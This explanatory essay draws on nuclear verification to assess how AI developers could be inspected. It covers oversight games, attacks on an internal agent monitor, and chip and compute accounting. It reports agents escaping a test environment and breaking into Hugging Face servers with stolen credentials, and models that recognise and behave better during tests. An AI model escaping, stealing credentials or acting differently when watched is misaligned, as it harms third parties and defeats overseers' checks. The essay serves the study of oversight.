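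With this access, METR could set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed, it said in a progress report that June (METR, 2026). It also thought that inspecting a whole company at intervals was much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model on the day of its release. Companies use their models internally before they sell them, so an inspection at release comes too late for some of the risk. Nuclear inspectors similarly began to look beyond declared facilities to the state as a whole after 1991.

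METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its public report, though it sent them a courtesy draft a week beforehand. But the companies could redact or anonymise anything unpublished about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR says it did so because it depends on good relations with the firms it inspects.

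Any company could also have left at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have announced it, so readers would not know if a fifth company had begun and then withdrawn. A company that left this way would have faced no public consequences, whereas Iraq could not turn UNSCOM away without the Security Council hearing of it. METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

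Outsiders have found faults in AI companies' systems when the companies let them try. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI knows its system far better than any outsider does, so this is some evidence that inspectors can be useful even when they know less than the company they inspect.

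### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and sets each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times, fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

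To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, but conceded that even this contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). The results became imprecise, and Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

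METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper's full title includes the claim that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

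Cost is one reason. To have two people attempt each of 50 new 30-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,000 hours of specialist work, or about 18 months for one person working full time, plus the time needed to invent the tasks. Ten people could finish the attempts in less than two months, but by then models' time horizons would have grown by another 40 percent.

AI is not yet much help in designing new evaluations. METR asked models to design some, and the METR researchers who scored the results considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can therefore make tests obsolete faster than they can help replace them.

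The UK institute had a similar experience with Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to test whether models can carry out a cyberattack alone. Its earlier networks contained a weak path for the models to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy has no intentionally planted route in. The work took five months and involved a security firm, which helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design.

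Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 that finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the test to hold for much longer, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the institute as caught off guard.

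Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model's true success rate on this network is above about 78 percent, since a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. But because the model never failed, the test did not establish how hard a network it could break into. The result overstates the danger to a real company in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

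If hacking skills grow as fast as METR's time horizons, the best models improved about 2.6-fold in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. An inspectorate that needs that long to build a test has to design it for the models that will exist when the test is ready.

Some tests still include challenges that frontier models have not solved. Irregular, a security company, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent of the medium challenges, a smaller share than of the hard ones, so Irregular's labels do not perfectly rank how difficult the challenges are for a model. The Elite result is reassuring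 for now, but a model can score zero whether it is far from success or just short of it.

Inspectors face a further difficulty when they test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In November 2026 three researchers writing for METR examined 19 tests of alignment, which look for misbehaviour, and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. A model that recognises an inspection might behave better during it, much as Iraqi officials tidied a site before the inspectors arrived. The finding makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not show that models behave better when they recognise a test.

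### What outsiders do not see

Every public model was an internal one first, so an inspector who tests only public models is always somewhat behind. The inspector falls further behind each time a company keeps its strongest model for its own use.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows how easily an inspector can fall behind. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. In its review of 8 May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. But METR noted that the review, which covered nothing more capable than Opus 4.6, did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR added a time horizon for Mythos Preview to its website the same day it published the review.

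Inspectors may also see evidence they cannot share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, and chemical companies make much the same argument when they restrict what inspectors' instruments can record. Without the redacted evidence, however, readers have to trust METR's conclusions.

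Readers have to take a lot on trust, because much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it.

### How far behind is an AI inspector?

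AI agents now produce far more work than people can read, so the obvious remedy is to have other AI models check it. The inspecting model will often be weaker than the one it inspects. An outside inspector may have only public models with which to check a developer's internal one. A developer may prefer to use an older model it already trusts over a new one whose loyalty is in question.

METR's doubling time gives a rough measure of the handicap. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is m months behind the frontier has a horizon shorter by a factor of:

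2^(m / 3.6)

An inspector six months behind the frontier is 1.67 doublings behind, so its horizon is shorter by a factor of about 3.2. At twelve months, the gap is 3.33 doublings, or a factor of about 10. If the frontier model's horizon is 27 hours, the inspector's is about 8.5 hours at six months behind and 2.7 hours at twelve.

These factors are fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the twelve-month factor between 8 and 13. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would shift both models' horizons by the same factor, so it would change the 27 hours and the 2.7 hours but not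 the ratio between them.

However, a tenfold gap in time horizon does not always reflect the same gap in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. An inspector with a 2.7-hour horizon is already well above that threshold, so the gap between it and a 27-hour model probably reflects a real difference in ability.

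The horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, which is a poor standard for an inspector. An inspector that must be right nine times in ten will manage only shorter tasks.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

The weaker model may still succeed, because an inspector does not have to repeat the work it inspects. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication. Similarly, a model that could never have found a long mathematical proof may still be able to check it line by line, and ordinary software can do so if the proof is in a suitable formal language. John Googin, the Manhattan Project veteran, recognised Iraq's enrichment plant from photographs without having to design one.

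As with nuclear declarations, AI inspectors can check whether a claim is correct much more easily than whether it is complete. If a developer claims that a program gives the right answer to 100 test cases, an inspector can run them. A claim that the program contains no hidden flaw is much harder to check, because the flaw could be anywhere and finding nothing may only mean that the search was poor. Many of the most important questions about a frontier model, such as whether it has concealed something, are of this harder kind.

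Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight suffers when the overseer is weaker. They treated it as a game between a Guard, usually the less capable model, and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They let many pairs of models play and gave each model Elo ratings, the system chess players use, with separate ratings for the two roles. A Guard's chance of winning is then:

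1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

H is Houdini's rating in the game and G is the Guard's. The Guard wins half the time if the two ratings are equal, and one game in eleven if Houdini is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by ratings from a website where people choose between two models' answers. They expected general ability to make no difference below some minimum, then to improve play steadily, and to stop helping once a model played perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game and applied the same approach to four games that resemble real oversight.

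| Game | What the Guard has to do | Projected success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side of a debate is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

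These percentages are projections from the fitted ratings, not counts of games won. They also allow for nested oversight, rather than only a single weak Guard facing a strong Houdini. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step, and so on up to the model people are worried about. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

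A chain of inspectors can improve on a single step only if the Guard already has a decent chance of success in that step. In a game where each point of general ability adds one rating point in either role, a Guard with an even chance against a model 400 points above it would have a 76 percent chance against one 200 points above it. Two such steps would both succeed about 58 percent of the time, which is better than the original 50 percent. But if the Guard's chance across the 400-point gap is only 9 percent, halving the gap raises it to 24 percent, and two steps would both succeed less than 6 percent of the time, which is worse than the single step.

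The differences between the games are more informative than the exact figures. In most of the debate experiments, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained nothing, because each debater had an equally skilled opponent to expose its mistakes. Even so, 51.7 percent is a modest result, since a judge guessing at random would be right about half the time. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdini more than the Guard because stronger models were more likely to produce a change that worked. They were no better at hiding working changes from the Guard.

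The study has limits. It used models from early 2025, the hidden changes were often obvious to people, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The games also do not show how many months of lag correspond to a 400-point gap. They do suggest that the same weak inspector can have a reasonable chance of success or almost none, depending on its method, and that success rates fall further as the gap grows.

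### Judging safety research

Inspectors sometimes have to judge questions that have no answer key, such as whether a developer's plan for making a model safer is likely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make similar judgements. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs, chosen partly using labels in which the researchers were highly confident.

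The researchers estimate that a human expert would agree with these labels 77 percent of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Guessing would average 50 percent, but with only 92 pairs, a guesser would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 tests out of 100, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them. But this is unlikely to explain a score so close to chance, since a model with excellent judgement should still agree with confident experts on most pairs. Models also did poorly on METR's evaluation-design task, where people had to judge the work. For now, an AI inspector would make such decisions less well than the experienced staff of a developer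 or inspectorate.

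## Which lessons carry over to AI inspection, and which do not?

Most proposals for verifying international rules on AI borrow from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed half a century of nuclear agreements to see whether governments could check a similar agreement on AI. Baker gave a qualified yes, arguing that with enough preparation the foreseeable problems would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators had already managed. This conclusion applied only to the training of very large models on thousands of specialised chips, with inspectors relying on mechanisms inside the chips.

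Baker's optimism depends partly on a generous reading of the nuclear record. By Baker's count, the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but Baker concedes that the IAEA's Additional Protocol is nearly untested against secret weapons work. The individual lessons of the Iraqi, Syrian and chemical cases are more useful than this overall record. Some apply to AI almost unchanged, while others depend on properties of uranium that software does not share.

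### Look for what nobody declared

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked what states declared. Baker lists experts' explanations for why negotiators accepted this. Negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that few states could master every step of making nuclear material on their own. They also thought governments would refuse far-reaching access, and they knew of no good way to find hidden plants. The first assumption proved false, and the others soon stopped being true.

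An AI developer could hide a data centre, a training run on chips that inspectors know about, or a model it keeps for internal use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) derives four tasks from the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness. Inspectors have to confirm that a company did the work it declared, and that the models, data and code involved comply with the rules. They also have to confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the company has no large collection of chips elsewhere.

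A cheat needs to defeat inspectors at only one of these tasks. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation in each of the first three but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the whole system would have only about a 20 percent chance of catching it. An inspectorate that spent all its money on better tests of declared models would repeat the IAEA's old mistake of concentrating on declared sites.

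One objection to searching for undeclared computing is that the search has no natural limit and could end with officials examining home computers. Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, partly to protect against such government overreach. They admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. The threshold will also become less useful over time, because better chips and algorithms let a developer do the same work with fewer chips. They doubt that inspection could prevent violations indefinitely, but it could reveal what the newest models can do early enough for others to prepare defences.

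This lesson carries over, but AI inspectors would have much the same trouble finding secret sites as the IAEA. Satellite images and electricity records may help. But China already has an underwater data centre, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a government could put a data centre underground or disguise it as something else.

### Employ people who know the odd methods

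Experts overlooked Iraq's calutrons because no efficient producer would have chosen them. An AI inspector could make the same mistake by assuming that serious training happens in one large building with the latest chips. A developer willing to waste time and money might use old hardware or spread the work over many small sites. Baker and colleagues note that training across scattered sites is becoming more successful, which makes inspecting suspicious buildings less effective. An engineer who has struggled to make such a system work would have a better idea of what equipment and network traffic to look for.

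Inspectors also need unusual skills to protect their own equipment. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. One hardware expert they interviewed said that security researchers had broken every type of security chip they got hold of. An inspectorate that plans to rely on such hardware should first hire security researchers to attack it.

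But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. John Googin could recognise an enrichment plant in 1991 from work he had begun in 1944, because the physics had not changed. At the pace METR measured, an engineer who left a developer a year ago last worked with models whose time horizons were about a tenth as long as today's. Rotation therefore makes more sense for AI inspectors than for chemical ones, although an inspectorate would still want a few veterans who remember abandoned methods.

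Both kinds of expert are hard to recruit because AI companies pay far more than inspectorates do. UNSCOM could borrow its specialists from governments, but most people who know how to build a frontier model work for the companies that an inspectorate would inspect.

Suppose an inspectorate has 40 specialists and each new one needs six months to become useful. If a fifth of them leave every year, it loses four person-years to training, or a tenth of its capacity. If higher salaries elsewhere tempt half of them to leave each year, it loses ten person-years, or a quarter. Inspectors who hope for a job at an AI developer may also hesitate to offend it.

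Governments could exempt these specialists from civil service pay scales, perhaps paying for it with a levy on developers. They could also borrow engineers from industry for short periods and not assign them to inspect their own employers. But borrowed engineers would have divided loyalties, as UNSCOM's inspectors did, and their employers' competitors would have reason to object to their presence.

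### Count the chips

UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological programme by comparing the country's imports of growth media with plausible civilian use. Inspectors could do something similar with AI chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Baker contrasts this small number of suppliers with the many sources of uranium.

Suppose that manufacturers have sold 100,000 chips in a country. Inspectors find 92,000 at declared sites, and owners have documents showing that they scrapped 3,000:

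missing chips = sold − found − scrapped = 100,000 − 92,000 − 3,000 = 5,000

The 5,000 chips may be in warehouses or on lorries. A dealer may have resold them abroad, or someone may have thrown them away without filling in a form. They may also be running in a secret data centre. Inspectors can use the balance to work out how many chips to ask about. They would need shipping records and visits to dealers to find out what happened to them.

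A gap of 5,000 chips is meaningful only if counting errors can't explain it. If the sales figure could be wrong by 500 chips and the site count by 1,000, errors could explain at most 1,500 of the gap. But if inspectors had only estimated the number at declared sites to within 5 percent, that error alone could be 4,600 chips, nearly the whole gap. UNSCOM had an easier task because more than 40 percent of Iraq's growth media was missing.

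The 3,000 scrapped chips are another weakness because inspectors have only documents for them. If the documents are false, the gap is 8,000 chips. Iraq created the same problem when it melted down munitions before anyone could count them. Baker suggests that inspectors could attend the destruction, or that owners could be required to store old chips until they are obsolete. A false claim of destruction would then gain the owner very little.

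Baker and colleagues count 5,000 high-end chips as enough for large-scale work. But leading developers were already using close to hundreds of thousands by early 2025, so 5,000 could run copies of an existing model but would not support a competitive frontier training run. Five percent matters more in a larger market. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million for data centres in 2023, and five percent of that is nearly 200,000.

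A false declaration would be easier to expose than a gap. If the owners had claimed that all 97,000 remaining chips were at their declared sites, inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 5,000 were missing, a random sample of 57 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Such checks look feasible even on a much larger scale. Baker imagined a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, where a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. Baker estimates that the IAEA already checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year. Chips sold before anyone kept such records pose a greater difficulty, because inspectors would have to trace their owners.

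### Find out what the chips were doing

Even if inspectors accounted for every chip, they would not know how anyone had used them. All 92,000 at the declared sites could be training a banned model. Iraq used up growth media when it grew bacteria, so the missing tonnes gave a rough idea of how much it might have produced. Training a model does not use up a chip, and the chip looks the same afterwards whether the model was for medical research or cyberattacks.

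Inspectors therefore need a second balance, in chip-hours. Running 92,000 chips for a 30-day month provides about 66.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work needed 60 million, the other 6.2 million would equal about 8,700 chips running all month. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, or the company might have run work it did not declare.

To check such figures, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, which they call layers:

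| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed logs of their work | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with declared work and repeat parts of it | Measurements are imprecise and companies may fake the work |
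| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other governments cannot easily check it |

The third method shows how random sampling could work on software. A company declares how it trained a model and saves the intermediate results of the training. Inspectors pick short segments of the training at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and check whether they get approximately the same results. But a company might fake a record that passes the test without having done the declared training, and researchers have not fully solved this problem.

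Each layer should be able to cover all four inspection tasks, so inspectors would still have some protection if one layer failed. The layers can also support one another. For example, a government that wanted to tamper with chips would need engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal it.

Most of this technology did not exist in a reliable form when Baker and colleagues wrote. They expected that a determined government could evade the technical layers unless much more research was done. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start with them, although nobody knows how well they would work.

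Even a complete and truthful record of training would not show that the resulting model was safe. Inspectors need good tests to establish that, and governments need sensible rules. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave both problems to others.

### Protect insiders who talk

A defector described Iraq's enrichment project in 1991, and former weapons experts helped the OPCW in Syria. In AI inspection, their counterpart would be an employee who knows that a company has trained an undeclared model or misled an inspector.

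Large developers have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is then:

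1 − 0.99^n

If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 94 percent for 287 people but only 18 percent for 20. A careful cheater would tell as few people as possible, and this becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but then at least one person would know it had been removed. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but employees who have seen a colleague punished may all stay silent.

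OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such disputes. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

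ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what they had done.

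The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with it. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

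These accounts do not settle who was right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate inspector. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees elsewhere may conclude that talking to inspectors is dangerous, because they cannot see what the researchers did wrong either.

Clear rules beforehand would help both sides. Baker and colleagues propose confidential reporting on a narrow range of agreed subjects, with possible financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff. If all staff meet inspectors regularly, an employer learns little from knowing that one of them did. An independent body could also decide whether a disclosure was within the agreed limits before the employer punished anyone for it.

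Insiders can be mistaken, hold grudges or exaggerate what they know. An AI inspectorate should therefore treat an insider's report as a reason to check particular records, and base its conclusions on what it finds in them.

### Leave room for an honest correction

Iraq had deceived inspectors so often that they could not accept its later account, although it was largely true. An AI developer could end up in the same position. If a company admits that it failed to declare an internal model, and inspectors then dismiss every check that finds no violation, the company gains nothing by opening the rest of its records, and other companies learn not to admit their own violations.

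Inspectors can make clean results more convincing by varying their methods. Suppose they are 80 percent sure that the company has another hidden model. They search five times, and each search has an even chance of finding the model if it exists. If the searches fail independently, finding nothing in all five reduces their suspicion to 11 percent. If all five share a blind spot, the last four add nothing, and suspicion falls only to 67 percent.

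AI developers could also create stronger evidence than Iraq had, which was only scraps of metal and the word of its officials. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that chips would sign as they worked, confirming which code and data produced a particular model. If the certificates were secure and nobody could delete them, a company could later prove what it had done, even to inspectors who no longer trusted its staff.

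Governments could encourage companies to correct false declarations by setting lighter penalties for those that confess voluntarily than for those that inspectors catch. Companies might then do what Iraq did and confess only to what inspectors already knew. Inspectors can guard against this by keeping some of their evidence secret, as UNSCOM learned to do, and reserving leniency for confessions that contain new information.

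Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to doubtful findings in steps of increasing severity. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand more intrusive checks on that point. If doubts remained, they could demand a temporary pause in the use of the chips concerned or impose a partial penalty. A company with a bad record could gradually return to milder measures by resolving the doubts.

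### Inspecting a whole company

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a much simpler approach than new chips and sensors. Under "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would each let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies. Inspectors could question employees, examine the hardware and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. AI models would search the records and flag possible violations for people to review.

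The proposal is a response to critics who say that an agreement to slow AI development must wait years for cheat-proof technology. According to AI Frontiers, companies already record most of what inspectors would need. Inspectors could first check whether the jobs using the most computing power served banned research, such as AI systems designing their own successors. To find secret projects, they would compare chip makers' sales with the chips at known sites, and also check satellite images and electricity data.

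The obvious objection is that no company or government would show a rival so much. AI Frontiers replies that rivals can already steal most of these secrets by hacking, bribing employees or hiring them away. This is only partly convincing, because a company that loses some secrets to spies still has reason to protect the rest, and foreign inspectors might also learn where its security was weak. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency's inspectors leaking confidential information, but those inspectors saw far less than AI inspectors would.

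AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. As Baker explains, they visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other means. The warheads they counted had covers that hid their design. Inspecting a whole AI lab would reveal the equivalent of that design, so the warhead inspections are weak evidence that governments would accept whole-lab inspection.

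Lying would be much harder if inspectors read everything, but people who knew this could talk in person instead, as Saddam Hussein did with his most sensitive orders. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might use either the company's own AI agents or outside agents that they trust. Outside agents would be safer because a company could tamper with its own, much as Iraq infiltrated UNSCOM's office in Baghdad.

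Whole-lab inspection would probably work best against violations that need many people and a lot of computing power, because these are hard to keep out of the records. It would need strong political support, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that getting this support is the main obstacle. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support international work on tools to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, but supporting such tools is a much smaller step than admitting Chinese inspectors.

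### What could start without a treaty

Some nuclear verification methods do not depend on radioactivity or on an inspector's right to enter. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asked whether each could have an AI equivalent. She considered how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could begin.

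Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and an AI model ranks them by relevance before analysts check them. A similar database for AI could track new models, research, patents and hardware shipments. She gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating, because companies already publish some information about their models but can stop whenever they choose. She gives compulsory hardware lists a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand them.

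The easiest tool to introduce, a public database, would give the least assurance. It might reveal a new data centre or a change in what a company publishes, but a company that wanted to hide a model would keep it out of the news. The hardware list would supply the figure of 92,000 in the chip balance, but Krawec considers it the least feasible tool for now.

A modest start could still be valuable. Baker found that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, as governments learned that they could tolerate inspections. The IAEA's reforms of the 1990s spread fastest where they did not need each state's consent. An AI agreement could therefore include broad rights of access from the beginning and let its inspectorate update technical thresholds by vote. Otherwise, every new kind of chip or model could require another round of ratification.

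### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many writers reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework, and Ian Stewart, who doubts that the IAEA is the best model. She says critics usually object that the two fields differ in their technology, in how rules could be enforced, and in the role of states. She replies that most critics reject a whole organisation, and that individual tools may still work without one.

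The critics' strongest argument concerns the technology. A particle of highly enriched uranium indicates the same thing wherever inspectors find it. Baker found no obvious AI equivalent of environmental sampling, because a dangerous capability leaves no fixed physical trace. Power measurements may help distinguish training from ordinary use, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to show what a model is learning. Unlike uranium, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

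Nuclear inspectors could also rely on a kilogram of uranium being in only one place. A model is a set of files, and copying it leaves the original intact, so inspectors could not account for copies the way they account for uranium. Inspectors who found and deleted 20 copies would not know whether there was a twenty-first. This is why the main proposals count chips, which a company needs to run a large model for many users. These proposals offer much less protection against a thief who runs one copy on a few machines.

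AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA could use roughly the same measure of a dangerous quantity of uranium for decades. A computing limit for AI might become too high within months, because a better algorithm could let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Inspectors would have to keep revising both the limit and the tests, and do so much faster than the six years it took just to write the Additional Protocol.

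AI inspection would share an enforcement problem with nuclear inspection. Inspectors could not make North Korea or Iran open their sites, and an AI inspectorate would depend just as much on governments to act on its findings. This is a good reason not to expect too much from an AI treaty, but it does not show that nuclear experience is irrelevant.

Baker points out that nuclear safeguards cover many private energy companies, so the role of states differs less than it may seem, even though private companies build the leading AI models. A government that signed an AI agreement would have to make its companies comply. It might be less willing to do so than governments were under nuclear agreements, because nuclear negotiators had seen what the bombs could do, while some of the dangers of AI were still speculative when Baker wrote.

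### What nuclear inspectors never had

Inspectors of AI companies would have some advantages too. Nuclear inspectors could not search every building in Iraq, but an inspector with access to a company's digital records can search every record. Suppose a company produces a million messages a week, 20 of which contain evidence of a violation. An AI model that recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one innocent message in 1,000 would give human inspectors about 1,018 messages to read. A small team could read those, but not the full million. The search covers only what someone wrote down and kept, so inspectors would still need interviews and unannounced visits.

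AI could also ease the conflict between thorough inspection and trade secrets. Chemical companies worry about what human inspectors will remember, but Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could wipe an AI model's memory after an inspection. The model could examine confidential code inside a sealed computer system and report only whether the company had passed. Human inspectors would need far stricter controls to give the same protection. Baker and colleagues cite a 2025 Oxford survey, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and others, which suggests that volunteers could do this work in physical isolation.

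A brief verdict from a sealed system protects the company but makes mistakes harder to notice. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on the model, the computer it runs on and the questions it is asked. The model would also have to be capable and reliable enough for the job, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI would reach that point.

An inspectorate can run as many copies of a good AI inspector as its computing power allows, whereas a new human specialist takes years to train. This would make up for some of the difference in pay. But copies of one model have the same blind spots, and a company that learned to deceive one copy could deceive them all. An inspectorate would do better to use several models from different developers, and to keep people who can investigate when the models disagree.

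Each time a stronger model became available, an AI inspectorate could replace its AI inspector and have the new one re-examine old records, much as UNSCOM went back to old aerial photographs to check Iraq's story. This could work provided that developers had to preserve their records and could not alter them.
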